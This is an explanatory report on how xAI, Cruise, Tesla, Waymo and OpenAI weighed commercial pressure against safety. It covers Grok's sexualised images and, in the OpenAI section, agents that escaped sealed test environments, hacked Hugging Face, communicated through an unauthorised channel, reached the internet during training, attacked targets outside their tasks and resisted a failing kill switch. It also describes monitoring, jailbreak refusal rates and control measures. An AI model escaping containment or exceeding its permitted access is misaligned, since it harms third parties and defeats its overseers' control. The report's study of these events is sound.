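Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". His statement covers only naked images, but the CCDH also counted sexualised pictures of children who were not naked, including children in bikinis. He also said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal and obeys the laws of each country or state, and that xAI immediately fixes any fault exposed by "adversarial hacking" of prompts. Requests to put a woman in a bikini do not fit that description. His remark about local law is consistent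 with the regional block, and it implies that legislators, rather than xAI, should decide what Grok may produce.

Musk also defended sexual content in general. PC Gamer reports that in March he said Grok's image generator may show whatever an R-rated film may show. He had earlier described the American rule as allowing "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans". The R-rated standard is defensible for imaginary adults, but the people in the altered photographs, unlike film actors, had often not consented.

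The company's warning to users relies on a stronger argument, that the person who types an abusive request is to blame for it, but the company can be at fault too. David Thiel, former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Siddiqui and colleagues that Grok was "completely unlike" any other AI service for altering images. The largest AI companies had usually placed strict limits on such edits, so xAI could have known how to prevent many of them.

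### Pressure from outside

Several countries blocked Grok, including Indonesia and Malaysia, which did so in January and later lifted their blocks. A national block cuts off every user in a country, including the harmless ones, so it costs the operator far more than a rule about bikini images would. X announced its regional restrictions while such blocks were in force and just after California's attorney general had opened an investigation. The timing suggests that the pressure worked, but the company did not say whether the blocks or the investigation prompted the restrictions.

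Apple's role is better documented. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reported, citing a letter to three US senators, that Apple privately threatened in January to remove Grok from its App Store. Apple had decided that X had largely fixed its violations but the Grok app had not. It rejected an update of the app and demanded more changes, according to the passage that MacTech (2026) quotes, and it approved a later version. Apple did not need a court or a finding of fault to do this, and it could have cut Grok off from new iPhone users within days, while the app was climbing the download charts.

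Regulators have been much slower:

- **Britain.** Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to reply and opened a formal case on 12 January. Three days later Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's new measures but kept the case open. By 14 October it had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had issued no provisional finding, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). The case concerns X, and Ofcom (2026) has acknowledged that Britain's Online Safety Act has limits where AI chatbots are concerned.
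- **European Union.** In January the European Commission began investigating whether X had assessed Grok's risks before adding it to the platform (Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026)). The case was still undecided in early December, when an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people began to apply. The €120 million fine that X received in December 2025 was for other breaches.
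- **United States.** California's investigation was still open in April, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue. If qualifying revenue included all of xAI's 2025 revenue, the maximum fine would be $320 million. A fine that large would be painful, but nearly a year after the flood of pictures, X did not know whether it would have to pay anything.

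### What the tool was worth

Worldwide downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December, according to the market-research firm Sensor Tower, cited by Siddiqui and colleagues. The app rose from dozens of places below ChatGPT on Apple's chart of free apps into the top ten. Musk boasted that it was reaching first place "in one country after another". It is unclear how much of this the editing tool caused, because the scandal also publicised the app, Musk was promoting a new model, and the paywall on X may have sent some people to the app, where they could still make pictures for free.

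The effect on subscriptions is even harder to see. Revenue from X and Grok subscriptions grew by $365 million in 2025, but nearly all of that year came before the surge in sexualised images. xAI needed to grow because it had an operating loss of $6.4 billion that year. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that Musk had championed "user active seconds", a measure of the time people spend talking to the chatbot. Former employees described the looser rules on sexual material as part of the same push for popularity.

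That is good evidence of a commercial motive for allowing sexual content, but it does not establish why xAI left the editing tool on during the first week of January. No published message or memo shows anyone weighing downloads against the harm, so the link between that motive and the decision is an inference. A tiny safety team, an owner who dislikes restrictions and confusion over whom to contact could have caused the same delay. X's safety staff had trouble finding out which xAI team to approach.

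French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise the value of his companies "artificially" (CP24's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value* (2026)), but no court has confirmed this. The prosecutors alerted the American authorities in March and summoned Musk to an interview in April, which he did not attend. Fortune (2026) mentions a report that US justice officials had refused to help. French prosecutors have also pursued charges against Musk and X over child abuse material, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *French prosecutors pursue charges against Elon Musk, X over child abuse content*.

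By then SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought xAI and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In its filing, SpaceX warned investors that Grok's less filtered modes could bring lawsuits, drive away advertisers and limit where it could sell its products. As of December it had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about Grok's sexualised images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. The sum equals about a sixth of xAI's 2025 revenue, though it also covers disputes unrelated to Grok.

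## Driverless taxis: Cruise stopped, Tesla and Waymo kept running

In 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) stopped the driverless taxis of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), 22 days after one of them dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. The regulators' cases over Grok, by contrast, went on for months without a decision. A company needs the DMV's permit to run cars without drivers in California. According to the *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the department can suspend that permit immediately if it sees an unreasonable risk to the public, and the suspension can last as long as the department chooses.

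Tesla doesn't need a driverless permit to sell Autopilot, because the system assists a human driver who remains responsible for the car. Waymo runs driverless taxis, as Cruise did, and kept them on the road while regulators investigated how the cars behaved around school buses.

### What Cruise knew and what it told regulators

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against a red light, then fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which braked hard but hit her too. The taxi's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side impact. It moved forward again, dragging the woman underneath it for about 20 feet. It could have continued for up to 100 feet, but stopped because it detected interference with a tyre.

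Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review Cruise's dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) published the review, which draws on 88 interviews and more than 205,000 documents. An engineer reported the second movement in a company chat at 3:45 the next morning. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed regulators later that day. While preparing to meet the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, a company lawyer called the dragging the "biggest issue".

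In the meeting, nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. An engineer played a 45-second video that showed it, but his home internet connection kept failing, and his colleagues waited for questions that nobody asked. Much the same happened with the DMV. NHTSA received a copy of the video that afternoon, and the DMV received one ten days later. Cruise was still telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman, hours after its executives knew this was false.

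That same day, safety staff and engineers asked whether Cruise should take its fleet off the road until they had a fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and chief operating officer Gil West decided that one collision did not justify this, given the cars' record of more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. Vogt reportedly called the collision an "edge case". Cruise knew about the fault within a day but kept the whole fleet running for another three weeks.

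The review blames poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found no proof that anyone meant to deceive regulators, partly because Cruise had quickly sent NHTSA the full video. It mentions commercial pressure only in passing. Executives were preoccupied with news reports that blamed their car for the original collision while Cruise wanted to expand in San Francisco. One wrote that the company was "under siege". Nothing in the review suggests that Vogt and West compared lost fares with the risk to pedestrians.

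The review was unlikely to find such evidence. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) points out that the law firm's clients included GM as well as Cruise, and that the review does not mention GM's internal discussions. GM was funding Cruise, so its executives had the most reason to discuss what a stoppage would cost. The law firm also did not review the cars' safety or interview any regulators.

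### The suspension and General Motors' exit

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver. The DMV complained that Cruise had not disclosed the second movement and that it had to learn of it from another agency. One legal ground for the suspension was that the vehicles were not safe for public use, according to CBS News' *California DMV suspends permits for Cruise driverless robotaxis*. Cruise could still test cars in California with a person behind the wheel.

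The order did not apply in Arizona or Texas, where Cruise also ran taxis, but three days later the company told NHTSA that it was pausing driverless service everywhere to rebuild public trust. In November it recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said an update would have kept the car still after the collision. One state's order had led Cruise to withdraw its whole fleet, which its own engineers had been unable to get it to do.

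The fines were small. Cruise paid $1.5 million under a NHTSA consent order over incomplete crash reports, two of which left out the dragging. It also faced a $500,000 fine for lying about the collision, according to a headline in 6abc's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024). That headline seems to conflict with the law firm's more lenient conclusion. Cruise offered $75,000 to settle with California's utilities commission. These sums come to about $2.1 million, or 0.02% of the more than $10 billion that GM had put into Cruise since 2016, according to Wessling (2024), in *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development*. Losing the permit mattered far more than the fines. Eleven employees involved in the briefings left, and in December 2023 Cruise announced that it would cut 24% of its workforce.

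For more than a year, GM's executives said that Cruise's taxis would soon return (Mathews, 2024). Then, in December 2024, GM stopped funding them. In a press release, GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and said it expected to save more than $1 billion a year (quoted in CleanTechnica, 2024). Its chief executive, Mary Barra, told analysts that a taxi business was "not GM's core business" (RetailWire, *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans*, 2024).

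GM did not give the collision as a reason, but the suspension had kept Cruise from earning fares while its competitors expanded. In October 2023, when Cruise hoped to grow, the commercial incentive was to keep the cars running, but fourteen months later it was to give up.

### What removing the driver saves

A driverless taxi saves the driver's pay but needs expensive sensors and computers, and staff who help the car remotely when it gets stuck. The table compares these costs using assumed figures. It leaves out costs that taxis with drivers also have, such as energy and cleaning.

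| Assumed cost per mile | Taxi with a paid driver | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Driver who costs $20 an hour and covers 15 miles an hour | $1.33 | none |
| Remote assistant who costs $30 an hour and serves 15 cars | none | $0.13 |
| Extra $100,000 for the vehicle, spread over 300,000 miles | none | $0.33 |
| Total | $1.33 | $0.47 |

On these figures, a driverless taxi saves about 87 cents a mile. If the driver cost only $8 an hour, it would save 7 cents a mile, so low pay weakens the case for automating taxis, as it does for call centres.

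Waymo's fleet was driving 2 million miles a week in 2025, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). At a saving of 87 cents a mile, a fleet of that size would save about $90 million a year. At that rate, recovering a $10 billion investment would take roughly 110 years, while a fleet 100 times larger would recover it in just over a year.

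An operator therefore loses little current income by stopping for a few weeks. A delay to its expansion would hurt it more, as would a reputation for unsafe cars that made other cities refuse it. These risks can encourage a company to pause early, which might reassure regulators, but they can also tempt it to play down a fault, since it could lose its permit by admitting one.

### Tesla: two million cars recalled while in use

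Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must watch the road. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because the system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla's remedy was a software update with more warnings, so owners could keep using Autopilot. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because cars that had received it were still crashing.

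Tesla could also have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads. The safety expert Missy Cummings testified at a 2025 trial in Miami that Tesla's decision not to do so in 2019 was "a way to sell more cars", according to News Anyway's *How Tesla Autopilot Crash Data Vanished and What It Cost the Company* (2026). She said other manufacturers already had such limits. Her testimony is an expert's opinion about Tesla's motive, so it is weaker evidence than an internal document would be.

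The trial concerned a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving on Autopilot at 62 mph when he bent down to look for his phone. His car hit a parked vehicle, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* breaks this into $42.6 million in compensation and another $200 million. Tesla argued that the driver was entirely to blame and that carmakers do not "insure the world against harm" by reckless drivers.

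The additional $200 million is punitive damages, which a company pays as punishment on top of compensating victims for their losses. Punitive damages can push *s*, the operator's share of the loss, above 100% in a single case. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn it or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. They argued that excessive damages discourage useful innovation, according to a Chinese-language report, 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

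Tesla has settled many of the other cases. One concerned a driver who died in 2023 when his car, with Autopilot on, hit a parked fire engine, according to Lambert's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (September 2026). 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reported that the judge had found the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed the family to pursue a fraud claim based partly on Elon Musk's public statements. The settlement is confidential, so other owners cannot tell what Tesla paid to avoid a trial.

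According to the same article, lawsuits over Autopilot and Tesla's more advanced driving software seek up to $14.5 billion in total. Tesla will probably pay far less, because claims often fail or settle cheaply, and Autopilot does not cause every crash it is involved in. Federal investigators found that the driver in a fatal Texas crash had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*).

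More than six years passed between the Key Largo crash and the verdict, and Tesla sold Autopilot the whole time. Courts can make a company pay more than the DMV or NHTSA made Cruise pay, but a regulator that issues permits can act before proving who caused a particular death.

### Waymo and the school buses

In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo taxi driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 similar cases since the start of the school year. In one, the taxi passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road.

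The taxis usually stopped for the buses but sometimes set off again too soon. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes Waymo's explanation. The company had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. If the software calculated that the waiting taxi might be blocking the bus, it could send the taxi past while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

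Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December, but kept the taxis in service. Austin officials said at least five more violations occurred after a fix that Waymo had announced (BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*). The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., when students travel (KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025)).

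Waymo "respectfully declined" the request, the district's police chief told CNN (quoted by Wilkins in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*). The company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and said its updated taxis were better than human drivers at this task. The requested hours include both rush hours, so Waymo would probably have lost many of its most valuable rides in Austin by agreeing. The district had no permit it could suspend, so it could not force Waymo to agree.

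On 12 January 2026, another Waymo taxi stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the taxi drove past. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that six vehicles, including the Waymo, had passed the bus during that stop, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The same month, a Waymo taxi hit a child who had run into the road in Santa Monica, California. The child reported minor injuries.

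In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked on 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents had occurred after the date Waymo gave for completing the repair. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations may mean that the second round of changes worked, but the taxis had carried passengers for months with a fault that the company believed it had repaired.

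### When stopping costs lives

The best argument for leaving Waymo's taxis on the road is that human drivers would replace many of them. The company says its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer that injure pedestrians. NPR notes that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer. In a 2025 paper in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo's own researchers found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians than the human benchmark over 56.7 million driverless miles.

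If the 91% figure is right, human drivers would have 100 serious-injury crashes over a distance in which Waymo's taxis have nine. Withdrawing the fleet would lead to 91 more such crashes if people drove all those miles instead. The real number would be lower, because some passengers would take a bus or stay at home.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. American drivers have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the distance Waymo had covered by July 2025. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have a 30% chance of driving that far without a death. Even if Waymo's cars prevented every death that human drivers would have caused, withdrawing a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would lead to about 1.2 more deaths over a year, and a two-week pause would lead to about 0.05. The case against stopping therefore gets stronger as the fleet grows and the stoppage gets longer.

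Vogt relied on a similar comparison when he kept Cruise's fleet running, but he had much less evidence. Five million miles is too few to establish a low rate of severe crashes, and even with a good average, it would have been unsafe to leave cars programmed to keep driving after hitting someone. Tesla would need a different comparison, because an owner who loses Autopilot will usually drive the same car without it. It would have to show that people drive more safely with Autopilot than without it on the same roads.

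Waymo's average record is also a poor guide to how its taxis behave around school buses. The NTSB's count of six vehicles suggests that human drivers break this rule often, so removing the taxis would not have made that bus stop safe. But a software fault, unlike a human driver's mistake, can recur in every car in the fleet until the company fixes it.

The Austin district asked for a restriction, which would have reduced safety far less than a withdrawal. The hours it named make up about a quarter of the week. If Austin accounted for a tenth of Waymo's driving, spread evenly over the day, the restriction would have cut Waymo's driving there by about 49,000 miles a week. At the average American death rate, human drivers covering those miles would cause about one death every 33 years.

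## OpenAI in 2026: what it paused, what it released and what it kept running

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI stopped parts of its work several times because its AI agents had broken into other companies' computers or reached the internet without permission. It kept releasing new models during the same months. Most of its problems came from systems it had not put on sale, so it could stop work on them without turning customers away, whereas Waymo had to repair taxis that were already carrying passengers.

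### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were meant to stay inside a sealed test environment, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and described tens of thousands of automated actions over one weekend, but did not know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI identified the models as its own on 21 July. METR, an independent AI testing group, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

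OpenAI first attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released, and a more capable unreleased model. In its full report in August, it attributed the attack mainly to an internal-only research model similar in scale to Sol. The models were running with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company tested the safeguards its products had in July and concluded that they would have prevented the attack. If so, withdrawing Sol from customers would have done little to prevent another such attack, though this conclusion rests on OpenAI's own tests of its products after the event.

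Weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It did act on a different problem, and by 20 July had paused its employees' access to a model built for long tasks because the model had failed in ways its tests had not caught, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

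### The August pause

After the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume.

OpenAI announced further steps on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, software scores a model's attempts at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued. It restarted the large run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. Work on customer products continued throughout the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

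OpenAI also slowed the development of Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack. On 7 August it had decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level of cyber capability in its safety framework, the published policy that sets out the safeguards each risk requires. The framework required the slowdown. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI told the White House about the delay voluntarily, so no government order forced the decision. There was also pressure from inside the industry. One technology executive told Axios in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that researchers feared the problem was more widespread than they had first thought.

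OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave one figure, for the software that now monitors its models' actions and reasoning during training and testing. The software uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

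The slowdown also carried a competitive risk. Anthropic had just said it would not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards, and both companies were preparing to go public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### Releasing a model rated Critical

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model at this level. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of its ability to exploit known flaws. Because it might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws, and during that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

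Two days later OpenAI began to release the model as GPT-6 Astra. A Critical rating requires stronger safeguards but does not forbid a release. OpenAI had written that rule and rated the model, and it also decided that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

OpenAI withheld Astra's most advanced cyber functions from ordinary customers. A small group of testers would get them first, and people who defend computer systems would follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For everyone else, software checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. Users of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may then have to approve the next step, but for businesses using Astra through the API, the task ends there. OpenAI warned that the checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. The restrictions probably cost OpenAI some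 sales, though far fewer than keeping Astra off the market would have.

The company supported its decision with two comparisons between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol refused 59%. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would still have an 83% chance of getting past its refusals at least once in 20 attempts. OpenAI therefore also relies on separate filters and checks of users' accounts.

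In the other comparison, OpenAI gave the models very hard or impossible tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. Both models ran without the safeguards included in the customer versions.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, got a less reassuring result. With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. The figure for Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The institute reported this on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began. Axios reported that the institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models in earlier cyber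 tests, only two of which involved Sol.

OpenAI's test counted attempts, while the institute's counted completed attacks, which also depend on skill. If two models try equally often, the more capable one will succeed more often. This difference could explain why the tests seem to rank the two models in opposite orders. Even so, Astra's result of zero in one kind of test did not mean it would stay within its task in another. OpenAI's case for the release therefore depends heavily on the filters and monitoring around the model.

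### The September pause

On 20 September a research model in training gained limited internet access and got answers from another company's chatbot. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* reports that reinforcement learning and employees' use of frontier models resumed on 1 October, so the pause also covered some internal use.

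OpenAI may have had trouble stopping the model. TechSpot wrote in the headline of *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* that the company's "kill switch failed". In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that it says can stop a research model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. It is built into the computers that run the models, so researchers do not have to add an off switch to each project. Such a system makes a shutdown faster, but someone still has to decide to order one.

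The September pause has ended, but with a lasting restriction: frontier models now train without a live internet connection. So that they can still learn to search for information and use websites, OpenAI built an "offline world" of stored web content, according to cash.ch's *Nach Hacks*. OpenAI also used a great deal of computing power to have AI agents look for weaknesses in its training environments. The agents found flaws in almost every service that still gave models some limited connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI published these results on 23 October, three weeks after resuming training. The same day, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, said they had identified several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, UA.News reports.

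On 18 November, OpenAI described its overall approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now prepares safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September, OpenAI had called for this kind of documentation in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. IT之家 reports that OpenAI expects these measures to slow its releases.

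The statement also acknowledges a risk from internal use. Once OpenAI's employees start using a model after training, they can give it access to more of the internet and the company's messages, code and internal systems. Cutting off models' internet access during training does not remove this risk, so OpenAI relies on monitoring and on the models' own behaviour.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and what OpenAI sold instead

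While training was paused, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to a model that had been on sale for less than a month. The news came on 28 September, just before OpenAI's developer conference. The new model had done worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Exame. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

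Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra could protect OpenAI's business as well as the public. A more capable agent can finish longer tasks, but if it also exceeds its instructions more often, the customer has to watch it more closely. Both the checking cost and the expected damage then rise in the formula for cost per accepted task. A release would also have come soon after OpenAI told the public that its agents had attacked another company.

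OpenAI sold GPT-6.1 Sol in its place, at about a fifth of the price of GPT-6 Astra, which was still available to customers who wanted the most capable model. Sol could attract businesses that found Astra too expensive, but customers who moved existing work from Astra to Sol would pay OpenAI about 80% less for the same use.

OpenAI then released more products. Its *Recent news* page lists GPT-6 "for everyone" on 7 October and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and its *Safety* page lists GPT-6 Cyber, for cybersecurity work, on 5 November. According to *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 19 November. Customers who had expected GPT-6.1 Astra therefore got another upgrade less than eight weeks after OpenAI cancelled it.

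### What the pauses interrupted

The table sets out OpenAI's main steps in 2026 and the kind of system each one affected.

| Date | What OpenAI did | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | Paused employees' access to a model for long tasks | Internal use |
| July | Stopped research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Training and internal research |
| Announced 18 August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks | Training |
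| Until 28 August | Held back its largest reinforcement-learning run | Training |
| August | Delayed Astra | Unreleased model |
| From 3 September | Released Astra without its most advanced cyber functions | Product on sale |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused its most capable models | Training, evaluation and internal use |
| 28 September | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Unreleased model |

None of the safety pauses interrupted a service that was earning money. OpenAI did stop new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September, but Aamir Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that this was because heavy use of Astra had left the company short of computing capacity. Existing subscribers kept their service.

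OpenAI's revenue rose by about 50% to roughly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a secondhand, unaudited figure in Sostav's *OpenAI реорганизовала подразделение робототехники и перевела сотрудников в другие отделы*. At that rate, about $109 million a day, OpenAI would have lost about $1.2 billion in revenue if it had switched off everything it sold for the eleven days of the September pause. It would have saved some computing costs, but it would still have had to pay its staff and much of the cost of its data centres. The company was already making large operating losses.

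### Costly restraint, or restraint where it cost least

The pauses had drawbacks for OpenAI. It delayed its best new model, held back its largest training run while Anthropic saw no need to slow down, and dropped another model just before a conference meant to impress developers. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the September pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*.

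Internal use is also worth a lot to OpenAI, even though nobody pays for it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports a survey that asked the company's researchers what they would give up to keep their most advanced coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. When OpenAI stopped employees from using its most capable models for just eleven days, it slowed the research its future products depend on.

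OpenAI has also moved people to safety work. The working time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend) rose by 77% between January and September, and grew faster after the Hugging Face attack. Some of the increase came from new employees and some from researchers who switched from other work. The clearest figure on computing is that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers, but this is not enough to work out what share of OpenAI's computers is now used for safety.

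A less generous reading is that the pauses cost OpenAI little. They lasted days or weeks, customers kept their service, and the company kept launching products. The shortage of computing capacity may have lowered the cost further, since computers not training a model could serve customers instead. OpenAI did not say that it used them this way, and research computers may be hard to switch over at short notice.

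According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November, alleging about 80 incidents and a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. These are one side's claims, but the warning signs that OpenAI missed before July support the idea that it was developing models faster than it could contain them. They do not establish that money was the reason.

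The pattern in the table fits both readings. The dangerous behaviour happened mainly in research and testing, so a company that cared only about safety would also have paused there first, and switching off ChatGPT would not have contained a research model. Self-interest alone could also have led OpenAI to the same pauses. In the decision rule, an unreleased model earns nothing today, so *B* consists only of future income, and *s* can be high when the agents attack another company, which can identify the culprit, complain in public and sue.

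The restricted release of Astra is better evidence of how OpenAI weighs sales against risk, because there the risk was in the product itself. OpenAI gave up some functions and accepted some interrupted work, but still sold the product. A popular product with a dangerous fault that no filter could fix would be a harder test. The nearest example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI restored for paying users despite knowing that its replacement was safer in a crisis.

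### Limits for every developer

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, addressed the race between developers on 22 November by proposing that they all agree on limits to how capable their models may become until researchers can monitor and understand them better. He warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

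Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token in a text. If *P* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, the model's loss is the average of −log *P* over the whole text, and

perplexity = *e*^loss

A lower loss means better predictions. Exame reports that the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. With natural logarithms, this means the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37% and 40%, respectively. Pachocki expects that new abilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50%, but does not know what they would be. He is extrapolating, and this range is not the limit he proposes.

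Perplexity would be hard to turn into a rule. Developers test their models on different data, so their scores are not directly comparable. A score measured at the first stage of training also misses later improvements, such as learning to reason in steps. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures because they come from its private code. Pachocki himself wants to combine perplexity with other measures.

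Altman and Brockman took up the idea in an essay on 30 November, hours after Anthropic announced its own delay. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may exceed human abilities. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass each agreed threshold. Common standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind careless ones. They write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control of the future, but they do not say who would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

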